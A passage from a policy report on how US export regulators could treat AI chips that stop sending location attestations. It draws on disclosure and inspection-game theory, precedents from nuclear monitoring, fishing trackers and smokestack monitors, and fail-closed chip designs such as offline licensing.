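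In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman and a buyer. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. The result requires communication to be free and the buyer to be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something.

With chips, unravelling would take a single step, because a chip is either where it should be or it isn't. If every compliant chip could always report, BIS could treat any chip that failed to report as diverted. But compliant chips also lose power and break down, so a missing report doesn't prove diversion.

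Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, explain why a company's manager might stay silent about bad news. Sometimes a manager has no news and cannot prove it. Investors can't distinguish this manager from one who is hiding bad news, so they don't assume the worst about either. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt". Smith shows that the more often managers have no news, the more bad news the others withhold.

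The same applies to outages. In the earlier cost example, inspecting a silent chip was worthwhile if its probability of diversion was above 4.8%. With 5,000 honest chips silent, as many as 250 diverted chips could also be silent before inspection became worthwhile for BIS. With 500 honest chips silent, the limit would be 25. Measures that reduce the number of silent honest chips, such as registering spares as offline or running a second verifier, therefore lower the number of diverted chips that can go silent before BIS has reason to inspect.

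| Assumption behind unravelling | Does it hold for AI chips? |
|---|---|
| The sender cannot lie | Yes, while the chip's key stays secret |
| Disclosure is free | Nearly, at a connected site; an owner who keeps a site offline for security would have to give up that protection |
| The receiver notices when something is missing | Only if BIS has a register of chips that should report |
| The sender always has something to disclose | No: power cuts, repairs and storage all stop reports |
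| The sender cares what the receiver concludes | Yes, if the owner wants to buy more chips; no, for a front company that has finished buying |
| The receiver can act on the worst inference | A buyer can simply pay less, but BIS needs legal authority |

The fourth assumption becomes more realistic with time. In the grace-period example, repairs cut the number of silent chips with honest owners from 5,000 to 50 in two weeks. By then, an honest owner would nearly always have been able to report, so BIS could be almost as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer.

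### The deterrence condition

Until then, BIS has to remove the incentive to fake an outage. Mathematicians have analysed this kind of problem since the early 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) worked out how an inspector should use a limited number of inspections.

Let b be the owner's gain from a violation that BIS doesn't inspect, and F the penalty if an inspector finds it. (In the previous section, F was the cost of a false alarm.) If BIS inspects a silent chip with probability p, the violation is worth on average

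(1 − p) × b − p × F.

Compliance is worth zero, so violating stops being profitable when

p ≥ b / (b + F).

If F is 19 times b, BIS has to inspect at least 5% of silent chips, chosen at random. The formula doesn't include the number of violators, which was the least certain figure in the statistical calculations. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for a state under an arms-control treaty.

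It does depend on the size of the penalty relative to the gain. The next table bases F on the maximum civil fine under the 2018 export-control law (the greater of $300,000 and twice the transaction's value). It assumes that a smuggler's profit is half the price of the chips and that BIS treats each shipment as one violation. It ignores prison sentences and lost future sales, which would raise F.

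| Example | Gain (b) | Penalty (F) | Minimum probability of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $30,000 chip | $15,000 | $300,000 | 4.8% |
| A $3 million shipment | $1.5 million | $6 million | 20% |
| The same shipment, if BIS collects one fine in ten | $1.5 million | $0.6 million on average | 71% |
| Any shipment, if BIS can never collect | Any | 0 | 100% |

A 5% inspection rate might therefore deter the diversion of single chips but not of large shipments. In the last row, a caught smuggler loses only the gain, so smuggling has an expected profit unless inspection is certain. If smugglers have already resold the chips and keep the money, even certain inspection would not deter them.

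The formula also assumes that an inspection always finds the violation. If inspectors recognised only half of all violations, perhaps because they accepted replicas like those in the Super Micro case, BIS would have to inspect twice as often. Shortening visits to cover more sites can be a mistake. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, which studies one inspector monitoring two parties, finds that the inspector should put all the effort into one site, chosen at random, if half the effort at a site would catch less than half as many violations. Counting boxes at two sites could therefore catch fewer violations than testing the hardware properly at one.

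Penalties imposed by mistake weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. In Avenhaus's model, if honest owners expect to lose half of b to false alarms, the required probability of detection rises from 5% to 7.5%. Severe penalties for silence can therefore be partly self-defeating if many fall on honest owners.

### Drawing lots and announcing the odds

If inspections followed a fixed schedule, owners would know when they could safely violate the rules. The inspector therefore has to inspect at random, as ticket inspectors should. In Avenhaus's example, a passenger compares the fare with the expected fine. If the fare is €3 and the fine €60, checking 5% of passengers is enough to raise the expected fine to €3, so dodging the fare is on average no cheaper than paying it.

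But if everyone paid, the transport company could save money by withdrawing its inspectors, and passengers would start dodging again. Avenhaus finds that when neither side can commit in advance, some passengers keep dodging. He also reports that Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. An inspection programme for silent chips could face the same complaint if it deterred cheating, because most visits would then find an honest owner with a broken server.

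BIS can avoid this trap by committing itself publicly. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, use the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, finds that an inspectee facing a leader complies for as long as inspections remain, even though the inspector uses the same random schedule as it would without the commitment. The announcement works only if owners believe it. BIS could publish an inspection rate slightly above the minimum, keep each draw secret until the visit, and let an auditor confirm afterwards that the number of visits matched the rate.

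The phrase "as long as inspections remain" matters because the inspector in Dresher's game has a fixed number of visits and the inspectee can count them. Suppose BIS can visit a site once in four quarters and F is again 19 times b. Von Stengel's formulas give the visit a 1 in 23 chance of falling in each of the first three quarters and a 20 in 23 chance of falling in the last. The owner can still expect to gain 13% of b by waiting, because there is a 3 in 23 chance that BIS will use its visit before the last quarter and leave the rest of the year uninspected.

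A separate 5% draw each quarter would remove that gain, because a visit in March would not make one in June any less likely. It would also take far fewer visits, an average of one every five years. But BIS would have to visit the same site more than once in about 1.4% of years, so it would need some spare capacity.

Von Stengel also finds that the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans, if the penalty is proportional to the gain. So BIS could follow the same schedule without knowing whether earlier silences had concealed violations.

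In any such lottery, a large outage would reduce each chip's chance of being inspected. If 10,000 chips lost power and BIS could inspect only 100, that chance would fall to 1%. BIS should therefore wait for the power to return before drawing lots. In the earlier example of a power cut, only 60 chips were still missing attestations two days later, so BIS could inspect them all.

### Four ways to change the incentive

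Besides inspecting, BIS could adopt rules that make silence less useful to violators. The table compares how four such rules would affect different owners. The effects shown are inferences from the models, since no regulator has publicly tested the rules on AI chips.

| Rule | Honest owner with a reliable site | Honest owner with poor power supply | Dishonest owner who wants more chips | Front company with no assets |
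|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage allowance | Rarely affected | May exceed it through no fault | Can spend the unused part on violations | Can ignore it |
| Burden of proof on the owner | Pays for record-keeping | Has many outages to document | May use a real outage as cover | May never answer |
| Presumption of violation after a deadline | At risk from long repairs and unregistered spares | At risk in a long power cut | Deterred if the expected penalty exceeds the gain | Not deterred |
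| Rewards for reliable reporting | Earns them | May miss out through no fault | Deterred if the rewards are worth more than violating | Not deterred |

**An outage allowance** caps the reporting time a site may lose, whatever the cause. The owner doesn't have to explain outages within the cap, so has no reason to invent an excuse for them. But the owner can use the whole allowance for violations. For a site with 1,000 GPUs, an allowance of 2% a year is 175,200 chip-hours, equivalent to 20 GPUs not reporting all year. GPU faults at the rates seen at Delta would account for two to seven of those 20, so the owner could divert at least 13 GPUs without exceeding the cap.

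BIS could close that gap by giving each chip its own allowance. At 2%, no chip could be silent for more than about a week a year, but a single defective chip could put an honest owner over the limit. One memory error at Delta, for example, lasted 17 days. A violator could also still use every chip for a week of forbidden work, so BIS would have to keep inspecting some silent chips at random even while their owners were within the allowance. The per-chip allowance would limit b, which lowers the inspection rate needed for deterrence. Emissions regulators instead limit the gain by replacing missing data with unfavourable estimates.

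**A burden of proof** is meant to restore unravelling by letting honest owners show that they had nothing to send. Suppose that owners can document the outage for 90% of the 5,000 honest silent chips, and that owners submit convincing false records for 20% of the 500 diverted chips. BIS would be left with 500 honest and 400 diverted chips without an accepted explanation. The probability that a chip in that group was diverted would be 44%, up from 9%. However, BIS would have cleared 100 diverted chips by mistake.

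Some honest owners would fail the test because their faults left no record, as with the server lockups at Delta. Others might stay silent because proof would cost them more than BIS's response to silence. For example, an honest owner may say nothing if an audit costs $2,000 and BIS's response costs the owner only $1,000. Smith describes a similar result for companies, which withhold even moderately good news when disclosure is expensive.

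Evidence of why a chip went silent does not prove where it is now. A letter from the electricity company confirming a power cut can be genuine even if someone removed the chip during the cut. BIS should accept such a letter as a reason to extend the grace period, but close the case only when the chip reports again or an auditor has found and tested it.

**A presumption of violation** would let BIS treat a chip as diverted once a deadline had passed, unless the owner showed otherwise. In the grace-period example, 500 diverted chips and 50 that had not been diverted would still be missing after a two-week deadline. If the penalty were final, the owners of those 50 would have no reason to finish their repairs, so BIS should reduce or cancel the penalty when a chip reconnects.

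A presumption also has no effect on a violator if the penalty is too small. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who must pay damages if an investigator discovers withheld information. When the expected damages are less than the gain from withholding, the seller makes the same choice as one who ignores them. Dye also finds that raising the damages can lead sellers to withhold more, because buyers expect to receive the money and so pay more for goods they know little about. The second result shouldn't apply to export fines, because they go to the government, but the first should. For example, a 10% chance of a fine worth five times the gain wouldn't stop a violator, because the expected fine is only half the gain.

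Collecting the penalty abroad may be harder than imposing it. A large cloud company has assets in the United States and wants to keep buying chips, so BIS can hurt it even if the outage was innocent. A front company can close and leave the fine unpaid. If BIS raised fines without improving collection, most of the added cost would fall on owners who can pay, including honest ones with long outages. Under a treaty, the equivalent problem arises when a government doubts that other countries would impose sanctions.

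**Rewards** are easier to enforce across borders because BIS controls them. For example, it could offer faster licence decisions to owners whose chips report reliably. Milgrom shows that when good results are evidence of effort, an employer should pay more for better results. Reliable reporting is similar evidence that an owner takes care, but it also depends on the local electricity supply. BIS could allow for this by comparing each site with others on the same grid.

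An owner who goes silent loses the reward, R, whether or not BIS inspects, so the required probability of inspection falls to (b − R) / (b + F). If BIS could collect no penalty, a reward worth half of b would reduce that probability from 100% to 50%, and a reward worth as much as b would make inspections unnecessary. But a front company that doesn't plan to apply for another licence wouldn't value a faster decision. A violator with an extracted key would also collect the reward, since its false reports would arrive on time, so BIS shouldn't offer exemption from random inspections as a reward.

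A front company with no assets and no plans to buy again has little to lose under any of these rules. BIS would have to take something of value before the chips were exported, which could be a deposit of, say, $30,000 on each $30,000 chip. If cheating gained the company $15,000 per chip, the deposit alone would reduce the probability of inspection needed to deter cheating from 100% to 33%. At 5% interest, an honest owner of 1,000 chips would pay $1.5 million a year to finance the deposits. A fail-closed chip, which stops computing when it cannot complete its check, would reduce the gain instead, but an honest owner's chips would also stop in an outage.

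## Precedents: how other regimes treat silent sensors

Regulators in other fields have had to respond when their sensors stopped sending data. Russian nuclear-test monitoring stations stopped transmitting after an explosion in 2019, and Iran had nuclear inspectors' cameras taken down in 2022. Fishing crews switch off their transponders, and pollution monitors in American smokestacks break down. In each case the monitored party can disable the sensor, and the regulator often can't tell whether an outage was deliberate.

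### Russian stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects data from a worldwide network of sensors that could reveal a secret nuclear test. Some of its stations filter the air for radioactive particles. The host countries operate the stations, as The Fiji Times noted, so a government that wanted to hide something could cut off the data.

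On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels. Outside experts suspected that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had failed during a test. Two days later the two Russian monitoring stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reports that the CTBTO contacted their operators immediately. Two more stations soon went silent. The Russian explanation was "communication and network issues".

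According to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019), the CTBTO said on 20 August that two stations were working again but did not comment on the other two. Public accounts disagree about the size of the outage. Bushuev and Lasica's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019) counts five silent stations instead of four. RFE/RL puts the total number of stations of this type in Russia at six, while Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019) puts it at seven. A public log of which stations had reported each day would have settled both questions.

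*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, a 2019 guest post on Arms Control Wonk, considers how likely it would be for the stations to fail together by coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of seven stations is out of action 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons. The chance that four or more are out at once is then about 1 in 5,200. Russia blamed the network, and a fault in a shared network would make a joint outage much more likely. But a single network fault should have silenced the stations together, whereas two stopped on 10 August and the others later. Anne Pellegrino, an expert at the James Martin Center in Monterey, told DW that Russia appeared to have stopped sending the data to keep others from learning about a radiation release.

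In 2019 the CTBTO could only contact the operators, tell the public and analyse data from other stations. It did all three, but had no penalty to impose. The test-ban treaty had not entered into force, because several states whose ratification was required had not ratified it. Once in force, it would let a member request an on-site inspection, which would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Russia said it was not obliged to share data on radiation levels, Reuters reported.

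The silence hid the nature of the accident only briefly. By 26 August, a University of Vienna (2019) page that followed the event was reporting fission isotopes that pointed to a reactor accident. Radioactive material drifts, so instruments elsewhere can still detect a release if a country switches off one station. BIS would have no such backup, because a diverted chip leaves no trace that even a nearby chip could detect.

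The case also suggests that an operator may silence a sensor on purpose for reasons other than hiding a violation. If Russia did cut off the stations deliberately, it was probably hiding a weapons accident, which the test-ban treaty does not forbid. An owner of AI chips could likewise disconnect them to protect a secret commercial project or because a military customer insisted. BIS could reasonably penalise the disconnection if the licence required reporting, but would still need other evidence to conclude that anyone had diverted the chips.

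### How the IAEA grades a problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much stronger legal powers. It inspects nuclear material in most countries to check that governments are not diverting it to weapons, and it uses cameras and seals to monitor the material when no inspector is present. An unbroken record provides what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge", so inspectors don't have to measure everything again on each visit.

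In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines three terms for things that go wrong:

- An implementation issue is anything that needs clarification or follow-up.
- A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors or cameras observed.
- An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or an issue that prevents the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about a country.

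Possible anomalies include a refusal to let inspectors in, evidence of tampering, a question that remains open after follow-up, and a failure to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason". The last category would be useful for silent chips. After a flood, for example, BIS could record that it could not account for 3,000 chips without suggesting that their owner had done anything wrong, and the case would stay open until someone accounted for them.

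When a seal breaks or a camera fails, the IAEA checks whether material is missing rather than treating the failure as proof that it is. Where checking the material would be difficult, the agency normally installs two layers of containment or surveillance, so that one failure does not leave a gap in the record. Its equipment also sends data about its own condition, which can reveal a fault or tampering early enough for someone to act. Similarly, if a server kept sending a simple status message, a verifier could distinguish a dead GPU in a working machine from a site without power.

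The IAEA's standard inspection criteria base the timing of checks on how quickly a country could turn nuclear material into weapon components, so inspectors accept shorter gaps for material that could be converted faster. The IAEA estimates that conversion would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

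By the same reasoning, the grace period for a silent chip should depend on what its owner could do with it before anyone noticed. A smuggler can use a diverted chip as soon as it is plugged in, but one chip can't train a leading AI model. A treaty body might allow several weeks of silence from a single GPU but only a day or two from a cluster of 10,000. The IAEA similarly accounts for quantity by defining a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

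The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability for its statistical tests in nuclear accounting at a small value such as 1%. That rate would be too high for chips, because on a register of a million chips it would produce 10,000 false alarms each time BIS ran the test.

### Iran's sealed recordings and missing cameras

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying these voluntary measures. Iran and the IAEA then reached a temporary compromise, which the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes. The extra cameras would keep running and the IAEA would service them every three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the agreement, the IAEA hoped to use the recordings to reconstruct what had happened.

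The compromise depended on the recordings surviving. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras and destroyed data. Iran did not let the IAEA install replacements until December, and the IAEA could not rule out that the workshop had produced parts in the meantime. International Crisis Group recorded that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its 35-country governing body, the Board of Governors, that year that confidence in the agency's continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time".

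Because of the lost data, the IAEA could no longer expect to recover a full record of Iran's production of two centrifuge parts. It could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the remaining recordings, but this is a weaker test because a false declaration about the missing months might pass.

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Thirty members voted in favour and only Russia and China voted against, according to The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras*. In a letter the same day, Iran told the IAEA that the extra equipment, including 27 cameras, would be removed. Inspectors began taking the cameras down the next day. About 40 others stayed in place, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

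The IAEA then estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. After that, it would need "significantly more stringent" measures. The Arms Control Association reported that Grossi warned a longer gap in monitoring would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to restore the 2015 agreement.

Grossi wrote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) that the agency still could not provide any information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges, because it had lacked access to the workshops since February 2021.

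The IAEA has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because of years of inadequate cooperation over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the significant quantity of 25 kilograms.

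For some of this period the IAEA has relied on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that these showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan that had held some of the uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, so the IAEA asked to go in, and Iran refused. In November the IAEA was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring can't go ahead while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections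 resume*, 2026).

### What the Iranian case implies for chips

Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement did not require the 27 cameras, so removing them did not by itself break that agreement. A chip owner could also lawfully leave a voluntary reporting scheme. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds has a similar weakness. A customer that switched off the software might breach its contract with Nvidia, but would break US export rules only if its licence also required reporting.

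Iran's announcement on the day of the Board's vote suggests that punishing a violation can lead to more silent sensors. Similarly, if BIS fined a cloud company over 100 silent chips, the company might disconnect its other 20,000 in protest, or its government might order it to. BIS would be in a stronger position if disconnecting chips meant losing something, such as the right to buy more.

The legal standard that the Board used in June 2025 is a useful model. Besides finding non-compliance, the Board found that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Like the "fail to confirm" test in the Chip Security Act, this standard does not require proof of diversion. But the Board had to vote, and did so more than four years after Iran cut back monitoring, whereas a regulation could set a date in advance.

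Sealed recordings might suit a data centre that refuses to send anything over the internet. The verifier's own device would log the chips' reports on site, and an auditor would collect them later. Karaj shows the danger of keeping the only copy on site. A second sealed copy in another city would survive a fire in the data centre, although the owner might object that this defeats the purpose of staying offline.

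Chips are much easier than uranium to account for after a long gap in monitoring. Inspectors have to find uranium and measure it again, while a chip whose key is intact only has to answer a new, timed challenge. If an owner cooperated, BIS could rebuild its record of 10,000 chips in about a day. That would be enough for export controls, but not for a treaty that restricts what chips compute, because nobody could reconstruct what the chips had done during the gap unless a separate device had recorded it.

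### Fishing boats that go dark

Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was designed to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals, so researchers can follow fishing boats across the oceans. When a boat disappears from the data, the crew may have switched off the transponder, or the satellites may have missed its signals.

Welch, Clavelle, White and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two explanations in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*. They looked for gaps of at least 12 hours that began more than 50 nautical miles from shore. They classed a gap as suspected disabling only if satellite reception in the area was good and the boat had been transmitting often just before the gap.

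An example with invented numbers shows why to check reception. Suppose a boat sends one signal an hour, and satellites have a 30% chance of receiving each one. The chance of missing 12 in a row is 0.7^12, or 1.4%, so with thousands of boats at sea, such gaps would appear every day. If the chance of receiving each signal is 80%, the chance of missing 12 in a row falls to 0.2^12, or about four in a billion, and a 12-hour gap needs some other explanation.

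*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* applied this method to data from 2017 to 2019 and found more than 55,000 suspected cases of disabling. It estimated that disabling hid up to 6% of the boats' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. More than 40% of the hidden hours were in four hot spots, according to the Global Seafood Alliance. Some were near the waters where Argentina and West African countries control fishing, known as exclusive economic zones. Another was off Alaska, National Fisherman reported.

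These are suspected cases, because no observer was on board to see who switched off what. Crews also have lawful reasons to stop transmitting, such as hiding from pirates or keeping a good fishing ground secret from competitors. A cluster of gaps along the edge of another country's waters is more suspicious than the same number in mid-ocean, but it doesn't prove that any particular boat entered those waters. Authorities can use a map of these gaps to decide where to send patrols and which boats to inspect in port.

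BIS could apply the same method to chips by estimating whether a report from each silent chip would have got through if sent. A chip that answered every challenge for a month, then stopped while others on its network connection kept answering, would deserve attention sooner than one at a site that loses its connection every week.

But the filters also create blind spots. A crew that switches off its transponder 40 miles from shore, or for only ten hours, does not appear in the estimate. The problem would be worse with chips, because a smuggler can choose the site. If BIS investigated only silences at well-connected data centres, smugglers would send their chips to badly connected ones. BIS could reduce this incentive by approving large shipments only to sites that show they have a reliable connection, or by auditing sites that do not more often.

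### When a fishing boat's tracker fails

Fisheries authorities also require many boats to carry a separate satellite tracker that reports to the government, and they set rules for when it breaks. Under the European Union's 2011 implementing rules for fisheries control (Regulation 404/2011), the captain of a boat with a faulty tracker had to send its position every four hours by some other means. The authorities stored these manual positions so that anyone could tell them apart from automatic ones.

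If the authorities had received nothing for 12 hours, they had to notify the boat's captain or operator. If this happened more than three times in a year, the authorities had to have the tracker thoroughly checked and investigate whether someone had tampered with it. After a failure, the boat could not leave port again until the tracker worked, except to have it repaired or replaced.

The manual report gives an honest captain something to do besides wait, and it makes it harder for a dishonest one to blame silence on a broken tracker, because a captain whose tracker is broken can still use the radio. BIS could similarly ask the owner of a silent chip for a daily statement of its serial number, location and repair status. A smuggler could lie, but someone would have to sign the statements, and making false statements to BIS is itself a violation. Prosecutors might find a series of false statements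 easier to prove than a diversion that took place abroad.

Manual reports are weaker evidence for chips than for boats. A patrol aircraft can check whether a boat is where its captain says it is, but nobody can see a GPU from outside the building. Boats must also return to port, where the authorities can enforce the repair rule, but a GPU can stay in a foreign data centre until it wears out. The closest equivalent to a return to port is when the GPU's owner needs something from a supplier, such as a replacement part, a firmware update or another shipment. BIS could require the supplier to check that the owner's chips are reporting before providing it, although withholding security updates might expose honest owners to attacks.

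### Smokestacks and the price of missing data

American power plants face a different kind of rule, which replaces missing data with an unfavourable number. Under the Acid Rain Program, a plant must hold one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, so its owner would save money if hours without data counted as hours without emissions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* prevents this by requiring the owner to substitute a value for every hour of missing data. The value depends on how long the outage lasts and how reliable the monitor has been.

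Reliability here means "monitor data availability", the percentage of the plant's operating hours with valid data. For an established monitor, the calculation covers the last 8,760 operating hours, which is a full year if the plant never stops. Such a plant could lose 438 hours of data, or about 18 days, before availability fell below 95%.

Suppose a monitor is down for 30 hours. It read 400 parts per million (ppm) in the hour before the outage and 420 in the hour after, an average of 410. In the last 720 hours of valid data, the 90th percentile was 520 ppm, the 95th percentile was 560 and the maximum was 700. The plant's maximum potential concentration, which the rules define separately, is 2,000 ppm. At this plant, 200 ppm corresponds to one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour.

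| Monitor availability | Rule for a short outage | Rule for a longer outage | Result for the 30-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is greater | 520 ppm, 78 tons |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | The average or the 95th percentile, whichever is greater | 560 ppm, 84 tons |
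| 80% to 90% | Maximum of the last 720 hours | The same | 700 ppm, 105 tons |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same | 2,000 ppm, 300 tons |

If emissions actually stayed at 410 ppm, the plant emitted 61.5 tons. Its owner would need allowances for 16.5 tons more than that if the monitor had been reliable, and for 238.5 tons more if it had been very unreliable. Neither requirement depends on accusing the owner of wrongdoing.

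The rule also gives the owner a strong reason to finish a repair on time. At 95% availability, an outage of exactly 24 hours would count as 49 tons. One more hour would raise that to 65 tons, because the higher value would then apply to the whole outage.

An owner can avoid substitute data by running a backup monitor. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required the owner to have that monitor certified before the outage, so that nobody could produce a convenient second set of readings afterwards. Plants with pollution controls can also use lower substitute values in the two worst tiers, but the owner must prove that the controls were working.

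Different procedures apply to monitors with little history until they have recorded 720 hours of valid data. These procedures stop applying after three years even if the monitor has not reached 720 hours, so an owner can't stay in the starting phase by recording very little. A rule for chips would need a similar limit, because new clusters have many faults even when their operators are honest, but a smuggler could also claim to be still setting up.

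The rule can undercount emissions when they are unusually high. Suppose the plant's scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide, breaks down and the true concentration rises to 1,500 ppm. The plant would emit 225 tons in 30 hours. If the monitor failed for the same 30 hours, and availability was above 95%, the owner would owe allowances for only 78 tons. Feigning a monitor failure would save 147 allowances, and the owner could do this 14 times a year before availability fell below 95%. Only substituting the maximum potential concentration would remove the gain completely, but doing so for every short outage would punish honest owners heavily.

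### Filling in a missing chip report

Substitution would work best under a treaty that limited how much computing a country or company could do. Suppose a site with 1,000 GPUs that are normally busy 60% of the time stops reporting for 30 hours. The treaty body could count 18,000 GPU-hours against the limit if the site had a good record, or the full 30,000 if it had a poor one. 30,000 GPU-hours is the most those GPUs could do in that time, so the treaty body would know the worst case, just as the regulator does for a smokestack.

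Missing location data is harder to fill in, because locations can't be averaged. The unfavourable assumption is that the chip has been diverted, and a rule that acted on this immediately would treat every power cut as diversion. But BIS could use the assumption to limit future purchases without declaring anyone guilty. Suppose a customer is allowed 10,000 chips and has 9,000, of which 300 have been silent for more than two weeks. If each silent chip counted as three, the total would be 9,600, and the customer could buy 400 more chips instead of 1,000. The customer could buy the other 600 once the silent chips reported. For a customer with a good record, BIS could count each silent chip only once.

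This would have no effect on a front company that had finished buying chips. The rule for smokestacks works because a power plant can't move away, and the regulator controls the allowances it needs every year it operates.

### Who has to explain, and by when

The table compares the four regimes.

| | Who has to account for the silence | How long before something happens | Automatic or political |
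|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-test stations, 2019 | In practice, nobody: the CTBTO asked and Russia gave a vague answer | Contact at once, but no penalty at any point | Political |
| Nuclear safeguards in Iran | The country has to provide reports and access | Recordings lost much of their value after three to four weeks; formal findings took years | Political: the Board votes |
| EU fishing trackers, 2011 rules | The captain | Manual reports every 4 hours, a notice after 12 hours, repair before leaving port again | Mostly automatic |
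| US smokestacks | The plant's owner | From the first missing hour, with harsher values as outages lengthen or recur | Automatic |

The automatic rules are better drafted than the political ones, but they also apply to companies and captains under the regulator's jurisdiction, who need its permission to operate, whereas the political rules apply to governments, which can refuse to comply. A 12-hour deadline for Iran would have made the IAEA's position clearer, but it would not have restored the cameras.

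An American exporter is like a power plant, since it has assets in the country and will need more licences. A foreign cloud company that wants more chips is like a fishing boat that has to return to port. For both, BIS could set deadlines in advance and apply them without judging whether each explanation was credible. Its 60-day policy for blocked inspections partly does this, because the deadline starts the process, though officials still decide whether to list the company.

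If a foreign government ordered every data centre on its territory to disconnect, the case would be more like Russia's or Iran's. BIS might then have 50,000 chips silent for a single known reason, and writing to the owners would achieve nothing, since reconnecting would break their country's law. BIS could stop further exports to that country, but getting the chips to report again would require diplomacy.

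## Chips that stop themselves: designs and simulations

BIS would depend less on diplomacy and inspectors if a chip that stopped reporting also stopped computing. Engineers have proposed several fail-closed designs that would do this. In these designs, the chip needs a signed permission to keep working, and the permission expires. None of them relies on an order to stop, because an owner could block the order by unplugging a cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an expiring permission is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

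With such a lock, an owner who disconnects a chip soon loses its computing power, even if BIS never investigates, but so does an honest owner whose network has failed. The table compares four designs: offline licensing, PowerCATS, its successor 5G CATS, and the restricted modes that Petrie and colleagues propose for "flexHEG" chips, which have a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor that enforces rules.

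| Design | What stops the chip | Honest chip in an outage | Violator who disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | It uses up its licensed clock cycles | Works on while it has licences in store | Works until the stored licences run out |
| PowerCATS | One failed check | Can lose its key for good | Loses the chip for good |
| 5G CATS | Its lease expires | Pauses at expiry, resumes after the next good check | Works until expiry |
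| FlexHEG restricted mode | It cannot confirm its location, or its rules expire | Continues with limited work | Gets the same limited work indefinitely |

### Licences for a fixed amount of use

Researchers at CNAS and RAND described offline licensing in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) then set out a version that could be installed through a firmware update. A licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that allows one named chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

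When the chip starts, it checks the regulator's signature, its own identity number and the licence number, which must be higher than any it has used before. It records the licence number so that the owner can't use the same licence twice. Then it counts down the cycles, and at zero it halts until it finds another valid licence.

The owner can request licences by email and carry them to the chip, so the design suits sites that stay off the internet. A network failure does no harm if the chip has a spare licence. If the power is cut, the chip loses whatever was left of its current licence.

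A violator could stockpile licences before disconnecting. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. But a licence on a memory stick works equally well in Malaysia and in China, so it doesn't show where the chip is. BIS would have to find out another way that a chip was missing, and then stop issuing licences for it.

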